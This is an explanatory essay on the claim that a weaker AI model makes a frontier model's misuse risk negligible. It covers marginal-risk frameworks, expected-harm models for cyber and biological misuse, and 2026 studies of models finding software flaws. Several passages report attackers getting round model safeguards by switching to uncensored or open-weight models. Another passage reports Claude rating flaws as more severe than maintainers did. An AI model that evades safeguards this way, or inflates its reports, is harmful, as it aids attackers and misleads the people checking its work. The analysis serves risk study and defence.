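# The argument that a weaker AI model would suffice, and when it answers a claim of misuse risk

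## What the argument says and where it has been used

The argument that a weaker AI model would suffice is a common reply to warnings about AI misuse. Such warnings usually concern a new model that might help people break into computer systems, make biological weapons or run propaganda campaigns. The argument is that a smaller, older or freely downloadable model can already do the harmful thing, so the new model makes the harm no more likely. Developers have used it to defend a release, and their critics have used it to argue that a model is less powerful than its developer claims.

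Suppose a company launches a chatbot, and a newspaper warns that fraudsters will use it to write convincing emails in a bank's name. A reader objects that the free model on his laptop wrote such an email last year. If fraudsters need only a good template, he has a point, because they could already have had one. But suppose the new chatbot can also correspond for a week with each of ten thousand victims, while the laptop model loses track of the conversation after the third reply. Then the reader has shown that one part of the fraud was easy before the launch, but the newspaper may still be right about the rest.

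### The basic terms

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A weaker model is less capable overall than the one under discussion, whether because it is smaller, older or cheaper. It may still do just as well on a particular task, and the argument depends on this.

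An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter, and that nobody can recall afterwards. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Open-weight models are often weaker than the best closed ones, but many weaker models are also closed. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm: refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access.

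Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Absolute risk is the total expected harm in a given state of the world. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

If email fraud would cost a country 100 million dollars a year without the new chatbot and 103 million with it, the absolute risk is 103 million and the marginal risk is 3 million. Marginal risk depends on who receives the uplift as well as how large it is, so a small uplift to thousands of working fraudsters may add much more harm than a large uplift to people who have no wish to defraud anyone.

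The argument claims that marginal risk is at or near zero. It does not show that absolute risk is low, since fraud may be a serious problem in a world where a free model already helps fraudsters.

### GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

People were already making this argument when language models could barely keep a story consistent. On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage of text for a page or more. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale, and would publish only a much smaller version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman and fourteen co-authors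 wrote that this staged release was meant to leave time between versions to analyse risks and benefits.

Many researchers thought the caution was misplaced. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in the field had reacted largely negatively, partly because they considered the model nothing special. Hugh Zhang of Stanford expanded on this complaint in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He wrote that it was not obvious that GPT-2 was better than comparable models already open to everyone, and that none of OpenAI's sample texts was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. He also compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which he thought had not wrecked society because everyone knows that people can doctor photographs.

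Eric Zelikman, also at Stanford, answered the critics in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He cited LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict a word from a long preceding passage. The usual measure is perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with a previous best of 99 and roughly 1 to 2 for humans. He argued that much of the "nothing special" criticism was about the model's design, which was close to that of earlier models. That is a fair point about scientific novelty, but it has no bearing on misuse. Zelikman thought the danger was volume, because anyone could use the model to produce endless varied short posts in support of any cause, which until then had required paid human writers. He conceded that a copy of the model would probably be online within months, and that the governments and large companies with most to gain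 from it could build their own.

OpenAI's reasoning moved closer to that of its critics over the year. When it released the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, one of its considerations was that many others could already train a similarly capable system. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of their Brown University replication and wrote that delaying release relies on the model being hard to replicate.

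With the November release, OpenAI reported a study in which researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of texts from three sizes of the model, on a scale of ten. The 355-million version (which OpenAI had first counted as 345 million) scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. These data support the argument from a weaker model, but only narrowly, because credibility ratings are little evidence of how cheaply somebody could produce a million such texts. The 774-million model was publicly available for comparison because OpenAI itself had released it in August. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

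### Open-weight models and marginal risk, 2023–24

The dispute returned on a larger scale in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked soon after Meta offered them to researchers under licence. Two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive in alarm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and explains why open weights worried people. Users can retrain such a model to remove its refusals and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them. The developer also cannot withdraw the model once its weights are out.

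Others doubted that the models' help added much to what a search engine offered. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported on how an open-weight model could help someone seeking a pandemic pathogen, and advised against letting weights spread. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary published by Stanford HAI, objects that the MIT group never compared the model's answers with what was already on the internet. Two later studies, by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI, made that comparison, and neither found that participants with a language model did significantly better than those with the internet alone.

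Kapoor, Bommasani and their 23 co-authors wanted to make that comparison routine. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Their procedure for assessing it, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. Name the kind of misuse, how it would proceed, and who would attempt it with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
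2. Establish the existing risk, that is, how much of this harm society already faces without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, whether technical (spam filters) or legal (criminal penalties).
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what is in Wikipedia duplicates a risk that exists already, while one that overwhelms the police or slips past current filters adds to it.
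5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, by strengthening old defences or building new ones, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

In the fourth step, an analyst can compare an open-weight model with the world as it stands, or with the same model behind a company's interface. For the second comparison, Kapoor and colleagues ask the analyst to examine how well the company's safeguards work in practice rather than assume that a closed release is safer.

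They worked through two cases. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. They judged its marginal risk low because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open-weight models, attackers had long had other tools for the job, and defenders could use the same models on their own code. They said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The second case was altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent. They judged its marginal risk considerable because, although Photoshop had made such images possible for years, open-weight image models let people with no editing skill produce vast quantities of them depicting specific individuals.

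In both cases, an older tool could already do the harmful thing, but that fact didn't decide either case. The assessments differed on who could now do it, how much they could produce, and what anyone could do to defend against it.

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps, and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that research at the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open-weight models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish on its own that risk has gone up. The same gaps limit claims that a model adds no risk, because a missing comparison might have come out either way. Stanford HAI similarly warns that minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks will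 not arise later. The framework also does not settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and covers only threats already identified.

The US government took up the idea within months. An executive order of October 2023 had directed the Commerce Department to advise on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments. Commenters, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, generally favoured a marginal analysis. One, the Center for Democracy and Technology, wanted the comparison to include smaller models that carry similar risks and are even harder to control, which is close to the current argument about weaker models.

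In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and from non-AI technologies such as search engines, and attributable to future releases over and above the weights already public. This comparison was meant to avoid regulating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA also warned that the existence of other, equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

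NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and, among other things, measure how long capabilities take to appear in open models after they appear in leading closed ones. It also noted that most research examines models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights might arrive only after release, when withholding them is no longer possible.

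These verdicts date from the period of GPT-4 and Llama 2 and are not findings about the models of 2026. Researchers have since tested small and large models on the same security problems, run models through simulated attacks on whole computer networks, and compared novices' performance on biological tasks with and without AI help. AI companies have published accounts of influence operations that used their models. Several groups now track the lag that NTIA wanted measured.

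### Three uses in 2026

Three disputes in 2026 revived the argument. In April the security firm AISLE used it against the AI company Anthropic. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, reported that small open-weight models recovered much of the analysis that Anthropic had showcased as the work of its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic used the argument against the US government, which had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same minor software flaws that had apparently prompted the order. In the autumn defenders of open-weight models used the argument against proposals to restrict those models. They relied on a narrowing gap between open-weight and closed models, which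 Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, also describes.

Anthropic faced this argument in April and made it about nine weeks later. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because the two disputes concerned different tasks, and a weaker model may suffice for one task but fall well short on another.

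## The premises and what each one needs

People usually state the argument in a sentence or two and leave most of it unstated. The full argument has four premises and two conclusions.

1. A weaker model can do the harmful task.
2. Would-be attackers can get that model.
3. They know of it and would use it.
4. With it they succeed as often, as cheaply, on as many targets and with as little skill as they would with the frontier model.

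So the frontier model adds no risk, and so restricting it is pointless.

The first premise, the sufficiency premise, is usually the only one people defend. *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, is typical. It describes a hacker who gave two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, little more than vague instructions and let them fill in the rest. Neither was still a frontier model. The newsletter argues that the same hacker could now do as well with the open-weight model Qwen 3.6, and that everyday hacking "does not require frontier models anymore".

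That may well be right about everyday hacking. But the sufficiency premise is about what a model can do at least once, under some conditions. The other three premises have to connect that to how much harm people will cause, which is what both conclusions are about.

### What it takes to support each premise

The meaning of "can" in premise 1 depends on how many failures are allowed, how much computing is used, and which scaffold is chosen (the software around a model that chooses its inputs, gives it tools and checks its outputs). Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress that an AI system can become more capable without any advance in the underlying model. According to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a model that never completes a simulated network attack with one amount of computing may complete it with more. If a security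 firm gets a result from a small model with a carefully built scaffold, the result is weak evidence of what a criminal without that scaffold could do, but it becomes much stronger evidence once somebody publishes the scaffold.

The word "task" must be used just as carefully. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as succeeding only if every necessary step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. A weaker AI model that does four out of five steps perfectly but cannot do the fifth has no chance of completing the whole task unless a person does that step.

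Premise 2 is the easiest to support. The security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that were labeled as not refusing requests ordinary models reject (Alger 2026, Security Magazine). People downloaded these models more than 22 million times in 30 days. Many of those people may have had no criminal purpose, and removing a model's refusals does not make it better at hard tasks. Still, a determined attacker can get a weaker model without safeguards.

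The evidence on premise 3 is harder to interpret. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected AI logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models. This seems to count against the premise, since they could have used open-weight models and apparently did not. But Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, explains that the logs are traces left by cloud-based AI tools. The collection was unlikely to include anyone who ran a downloaded model with other software, so it is a poor guide to how common that is.

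Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) seems to point the other way. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None used the stronger Fable or Mythos-class models, except in one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The attackers managed with weaker models, but they may have had little choice, because Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos will do in harmful cyber tasks. Their use of Opus also can't show what they would have done with Mythos if it had no safeguards.

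Most of the disagreement is over Premise 4, although people seldom state it. Sceptics of AI risk sometimes point out that a terrorist could eventually do with Google Scholar anything he could do with a language model, and that the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon carried out a biological attack decades before language models existed. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* replies that capability is better understood in terms of how much time and effort a task takes than as something a person either has or lacks. Suppose a project takes two years with one tool and two months with another. Both tools make it possible, but fewer people will finish the two-year version, and many will never start it.

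Premise 4 also depends on which frontier model is under discussion. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested at the time. AISI found that it performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. On those tasks, the premise could be true if the frontier model is Claude Opus 4.6 but false if it is one released in June.

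### From "possible" to "equally likely"

To find out whether a model adds risk, one has to count the people who would use it and how well they would do. Since a model may help an expert and a beginner very differently, the sum runs over groups of people:

expected harm = sum over groups of (number who try × chance of success × harm per success)

The marginal risk is the difference between this sum with the frontier model and without it, when the weaker model is available in both cases. Anterola and colleagues use the same product for each type of cyberattack, and sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled people who attack in large numbers to nation states. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the first factor into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI can draw new people into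 an activity as well as speed up those already in it.

Here is an example with made-up figures. Ten experts and 1,000 novices each attempt the same crime once.

| Group | Number who try | Chance with weaker model | Expected successes | Chance with frontier model | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 50% | 5 | 60% | 6 |
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 20 |
| Total | 1,010 | | 6 | | 26 |

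Premises 1, 2 and 3 are all true in this example. The weaker model can do the task, everybody has it, and everybody would use it if they had nothing better. The frontier model still raises expected successes from 6 to 26, which adds 20 million dollars of expected harm if each success costs its victim a million dollars.

If the frontier model's success rates are instead the same as the weaker model's, at 50% for experts and 0.1% for novices, expected successes are 6 with either model, so the frontier model adds none. The argument is valid as long as the number of people who try and the harm per success also stay the same. If the frontier model's fame led another 1,000 novices to try, there would be one more expected success even with the novice success rate still at 0.1%.

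The table also shows how easily a test can miss the difference. If a security company asked only its own experts to try both models, it would see success rates of 50% and 60%, which look close, and it would miss the novices, who account for 19 of the 20 extra successes. Testing novices might not reveal the difference either. If 50 novices tried the task with the frontier model, there would be a 36% chance that none succeeded (0.98^50), even though the model makes them 20 times as likely to succeed as before. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence for premise 4 when success is rare and many people might try.

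Experts can sometimes account for most of the added harm. Suppose the success rates are the same as in the table, but an expert's success causes 10 million dollars of harm and a novice's only 10,000. The frontier model then adds about 10.2 million dollars of expected harm, of which experts account for 10 million. For a crime like that, testing the experts would be the right choice.

Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, has built a model of this kind for a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group sets off an epidemic. His paper, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), divides the people who might try into about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 20 million people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He assumes that a future AI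 system could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. In his estimates, the share able to make a virus in a laboratory rises from 20% to 40% among the biologists and from 1% to 11% among the graduates, which adds about 30,000 capable biologists and two million capable graduates. He also assumes that the share who would try doubles among the graduates and the others but stays the same among the biologists.

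In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The attack was possible before, and he does not assume that a successful one kills more people. His 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the first probability and 0.15% to 13% for the second, and they overlap. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's baseline is also a world without such a coach, so testing premise 4 would mean making the same estimate for a weaker model and comparing the two.

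*Who Should We Fear More*, which also models biological risk as a chain of steps, suggests why the less skilled groups matter so much. If an attack requires many steps, the likely culprit has great resources, even though such people are rare. As the number of steps falls, the far more numerous people with few resources can quickly become the more likely culprits. A frontier model that removes steps for beginners could therefore change who is most likely to attack, even if it barely helps experts.

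### Three conditions for risk to stay the same

Even if two models are equally capable, misuse could increase when the second one becomes available. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this for a company that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival already offers a similar model with weaker ones. They gave three conditions under which misuse risk would stay the same, and noted that there may be others. The conditions assume equal capability, so anyone who applies them to a weaker model must also establish premise 4.

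The first condition is that attackers know about the rival's risky model. Williams and colleagues rate this "questionable". Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker may pick a famous model over a more capable one he has never heard of. The best reply is that criminals share what they learn about models. ReliaQuest's *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026) reports that criminals routinely complain that the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT make their attacks less consistent. SecurityBrief UK, reporting on the same research, says that criminals increasingly prefer open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. States also know about the alternatives. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their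 attacks since they began handing tasks to AI.

This reply works well for organised groups but is weaker for a beginner who belongs to no forum and uses whichever chatbot he already has. The forum evidence also gives some reason to doubt that restrictions are pointless. SecurityBrief UK notes that the open-weight models may not match the strongest frontier models. If so, safeguards have achieved part of their purpose by pushing some criminals towards less capable tools.

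The second condition is low switching costs, which Williams and colleagues also rate "questionable". They think these costs are probably low in most cases but could be relatively high for a move from a closed model to an open-weight one, since the user may need suitable hardware and has to fit the model into his other software. Biasini gives a counterexample from the Talos logs, in which one hacker abandoned a restricted model for an uncensored version that completed the task. This one case shows that switching can be easy for someone already working on an attack. A criminal group can also spread the cost of switching over hundreds of later attacks.

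Beginners may be less persistent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from the time it takes to cause a particular harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. On that approach, a delay of a few days that wouldn't deter a professional could lead many novices to give up. The difficulty of switching then reduces the number who try, which is the first factor in the formula, even if those who switch succeed as often as before.

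The third condition is that attackers gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is "unlikely", because models may have different strengths. Research on combining models has found that people can sometimes do more harm with several models than with any one of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers using more than one model, though they may do so for convenience.

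A defender of the argument can answer that attackers can already combine existing models, so another model helps them only if it does some part of the work better than all of those. That is a good answer, but it makes premise 4 harder to establish. A weaker model that matches the frontier model on average could still be worse at one difficult step, and an attacker could use the frontier model for that step alone. The comparison therefore has to cover each part of the task as well as the overall score.

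### Three statements the argument may target

People who reply that a weaker model could do the same thing may be disputing that the new model is dangerous, that it adds danger, or that the benefits of restricting it outweigh the drawbacks. The sufficiency premise affects each claim differently.

The argument does not refute the first statement. If a weaker model and a frontier model can both help someone commit a serious crime, both are dangerous. In the version of the example with equal success rates, six crimes still happen. Analysts often prefer to estimate marginal risk because, as Williams and colleagues explain, the absolute risk of rare catastrophes is very hard to quantify. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judging every new model only against existing ones could let total risk grow exponentially.

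The argument can defeat only the second statement, that the model adds danger, and it does so if all four premises hold at least approximately. If novices in the example succeeded 0.11% of the time with the frontier model and experts did no better than before, expected successes would rise from 6 to 6.1, which few people would call a meaningful increase. Showing that the frontier model scores higher on a test is not enough to rebut the argument. If the score measures something that was never an obstacle for attackers, their chance of success may hardly change.

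Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents, which may be less than the marginal risk. The example in the original table can be extended to a developer that adds safeguards. All ten experts and half the novices get round them, while the other 500 novices fall back on the weaker model. Expected successes are then 6 among the experts, 10 among the novices who still have the frontier model and 0.5 among the rest, or 16.5 altogether. The safeguards prevent 9.5 of the 20 crimes that the frontier model would otherwise add. Anterola and colleagues include this effect in their model as a multiplier for how a developer releases an AI model. It equals 1 for public access through a programming interface, falls below 1 for restricted access and can exceed 1 for open weights. Their values are illustrative, and they say that what matters is whether safeguards keep out the kinds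 of attacker who cause most of the expected harm.

One has to weigh the harm a restriction prevents against what everyone else loses. NTIA's 2024 report credits open weights with bringing less well-funded people into AI research, spreading control of the market beyond a few large developers and letting users keep their data to themselves. Safeguards on closed models also burden legitimate users. Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who look for software flaws for a living. A restriction that prevents 9.5 crimes could be worthwhile if it inconveniences a few hundred such people for an afternoon, but not if it stops thousands of them from repairing software.

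If the frontier model adds no danger, restricting it alone prevents no misuse while attackers can use the weaker model instead. If the weaker model is open-weight, they could use it indefinitely. But if it is closed, its developer can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, so evidence that it can do the harmful task is a reason to restrict both models.

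## Finding software flaws, in part and in whole

Researchers can test the argument unusually directly in software security by giving a weaker model the same code in which a frontier model found a flaw. Several security companies did this soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISLE got good results from small open-weight models, but another company reported that even leading closed models missed the same flaws unless given large hints. Both companies had reasonable evidence, because they tested the models on different parts of the job.

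### The stages of the work

Fort divides the work into separate tasks, which come to five if one includes attacking:

1. Searching: deciding which parts of a program, out of perhaps hundreds of thousands of files, deserve a close look.
2. Detection: spotting what is wrong with a given piece of code.
3. Verification: checking that a suspected flaw is real and judging how serious it is. A report of a flaw where there is none is a false positive.
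4. Patching: correcting the code without breaking anything else.
5. Building an attack: turning the flaw into something that works against a running system.

A defender needs the first four and an attacker needs all but the fourth. Neither gets far with detection alone. A proofreader who always spots the misprint on a page known to contain one may still be hopeless at proofreading an encyclopaedia if he also reports misprints on clean pages. A model with the same weakness can be very useful to a team that has other ways to choose which code to examine and to check the model's reports, but nearly useless to someone who has neither.

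### What Anthropic reported

On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They described a few that developers had already patched, including a subtle 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a more straightforward one in a related system, FreeBSD. A third, in the video library FFmpeg, had gone undetected through 16 years of heavy testing. They said there were thousands of other serious flaws, but over 99% of all the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they could not describe those.

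Their scaffold was simple. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked Mythos, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of it then took one file each, read the code, ran the program to test their suspicions, and either wrote a report or concluded that there was nothing to find. A final copy filtered out the trivial reports, and people checked the most serious ones before they went to the program's developers. Mythos therefore did the searching and detection, and much of the verification.

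A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the famous 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. They also reported a large advance in building attacks, which is a different task from finding flaws and was central to Anthropic's reasons for restricting access.

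Anthropic benefits commercially when people think its models are powerful, so outside checks matter. Security contractors hired by the company reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, objected that these figures left out how often Mythos had flagged code that had no flaw. His objection was fair, and false positives also turned out to be a problem for Anthropic's critics.

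### AISLE's replication

AISLE tested how much of the published analysis a cheap model could recover once someone had narrowed the search. Fort's team extracted the function (a named block of code that does one job) containing the FreeBSD flaw, explained its place in the system and the source of its input, and asked each of eight models a single question. For the OpenBSD flaw, the question also told the models which kind of behaviour to consider. The models had no tools and could not run the code.

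All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to find. GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full published explanation, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

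Fort called the study's results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and said they did not show that open models could find the FreeBSD flaw and turn it into an attack from start to finish. He also did not deny that Mythos was very capable. He argued that a well-built scaffold gives a model the same kind of narrowed context, so a company's advantage comes from the scaffold. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

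Soon after publication, a reader named Chase Brower fed one of the small models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions through the set of models. Six of them have three complete runs on each version:

| Model | Flawed code: runs that reported the flaw | Corrected code: runs that called it safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
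| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Only one model was right every time. The bottom three reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their reports did not distinguish between the two. This makes the eight-out-of-eight result much weaker evidence, since a program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have passed that test. Fort published the new results and argued that they showed why the system around the model matters. They do, but they also show that most of these models could not do the third stage on their own.

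### False alarms in a large program

False positives create far more work when a model has to search a whole program. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and two models each catch all 10. The first wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions and the second 0.1%. Suppose also that an expert needs half an hour to check each report.

| | 10% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
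|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of reports that are real | 0.1% | 9% |
| Time to check every report | about 5,000 hours | 55 hours |
| Average number of reports checked to reach the first real flaw | about 910 | about 10 |

On a test containing only flawed functions, the two models would get the same perfect score. In practice, a defender would need about two and a half years to check the first model's reports and less than two weeks to check the second's. An attacker has less to check, because he may need only one flaw and can stop when he finds it. Even so, he would spend about eleven weeks on the first model's reports and five hours on the second's. The sufficiency premise is therefore true of both models, but premise 4, that attackers would succeed with the same effort using either, is false.

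For free software, this sorting often falls to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes what happened to curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project first received a flood of worthless AI-written reports, which he calls "slop", and closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. From about March 2026 the reports were good, but there were so many that he calls the result "high quality chaos".

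Anthropic pays six outside security firms to sort its findings, but they can't keep up. Its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows that by 2 November 2026 the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376. The company calls human review the rate-limiting step. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), an earlier update on the programme that gives selected defenders access to Mythos, reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

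The firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed candidates to be real. This share of correct reports corresponds to the 9% in the table, so on this evidence Anthropic's models produce a much cleaner list than either imaginary model. But the reviewed reports may have been the most promising ones. When the figure stood at 90.8% of 1,900, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported a warning from the software company Echo that those 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude also rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. An inflated rating takes up somebody's time even when the flaw is real. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck,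 sells vulnerability data, and Echo sells supply-chain security, so neither is a disinterested critic.

Software can do part of the sorting. Many serious flaws make a program misuse its memory, and a standard tool can confirm this by monitoring the program as it runs. Carlini and colleagues say they sent Firefox's developers 112 such reports from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that every one was real. This is good evidence for the argument from a weaker model, because a reliable check made up for whatever the older model lacked in judgement. The tool helps less with flaws that cause no crash, such as a mistake about which certificates to trust.

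### From one function to one file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models with less help. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. This was closer to Anthropic's procedure, in which each copy of Mythos also started from a file. Three of the models were closed (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) as open-source. Each model had eight runs.

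Across both flaws, only 3 of the 80 runs named the right function as their main finding, and none gave a complete explanation. Another 18 mentioned the right function but put something else first. Opus 4.6 did this in 7 of its 8 runs on FreeBSD, so a person reading those reports from the top would have started in the wrong place.

Semgrep then gave the models only the function that contained the flaw. On FreeBSD, the closed models now identified the nature of the problem in all 24 runs. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 explained the flaw fully in one run and gave two of the three necessary parts of the explanation in the other seven, while Gemini missed the flaw in all eight runs. DeepSeek once described every part of the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

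Semgrep announced that none of the models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". For FreeBSD, this overstates the help needed, since Semgrep's own data show that the closed models only had to be given the right function. Eight runs is also a small number. A model with a 10% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would miss it all eight times in 43% of such tests, and Anthropic had used a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Semgrep sells a conventional code scanner and recommends using one to pick out code for a language model to examine. It had also received a grant from OpenAI to use OpenAI's models for security work.

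Opus 4.6 failed to find the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, but found it in all three runs reported in Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Vidoc had the model plan its own search by dividing the file into chunks, then sent a separate agent to examine each one. The agents could look at other files to test their suspicions. With this scaffold, the model did the narrowing that AISLE's staff had done by hand.

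Vidoc's other results were mixed. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw. Both models found a flaw in the encryption library Botan in all three runs, but they only got close to the flaws in FFmpeg and in another encryption library, wolfSSL. Vidoc had also picked the right file in advance, and it didn't report how many false alarms the other chunks produced. These were two of the strongest models available to the public, so the study provides little evidence about small ones. Vidoc, too, sells a tool for finding flaws.

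### Small models on a whole codebase

AISLE's second study, Fort's *System Over Model*, addressed the most obvious weakness of its first. It describes a scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw over several sceptical rounds. During these rounds it can search the rest of the code for text, but it never runs the program.

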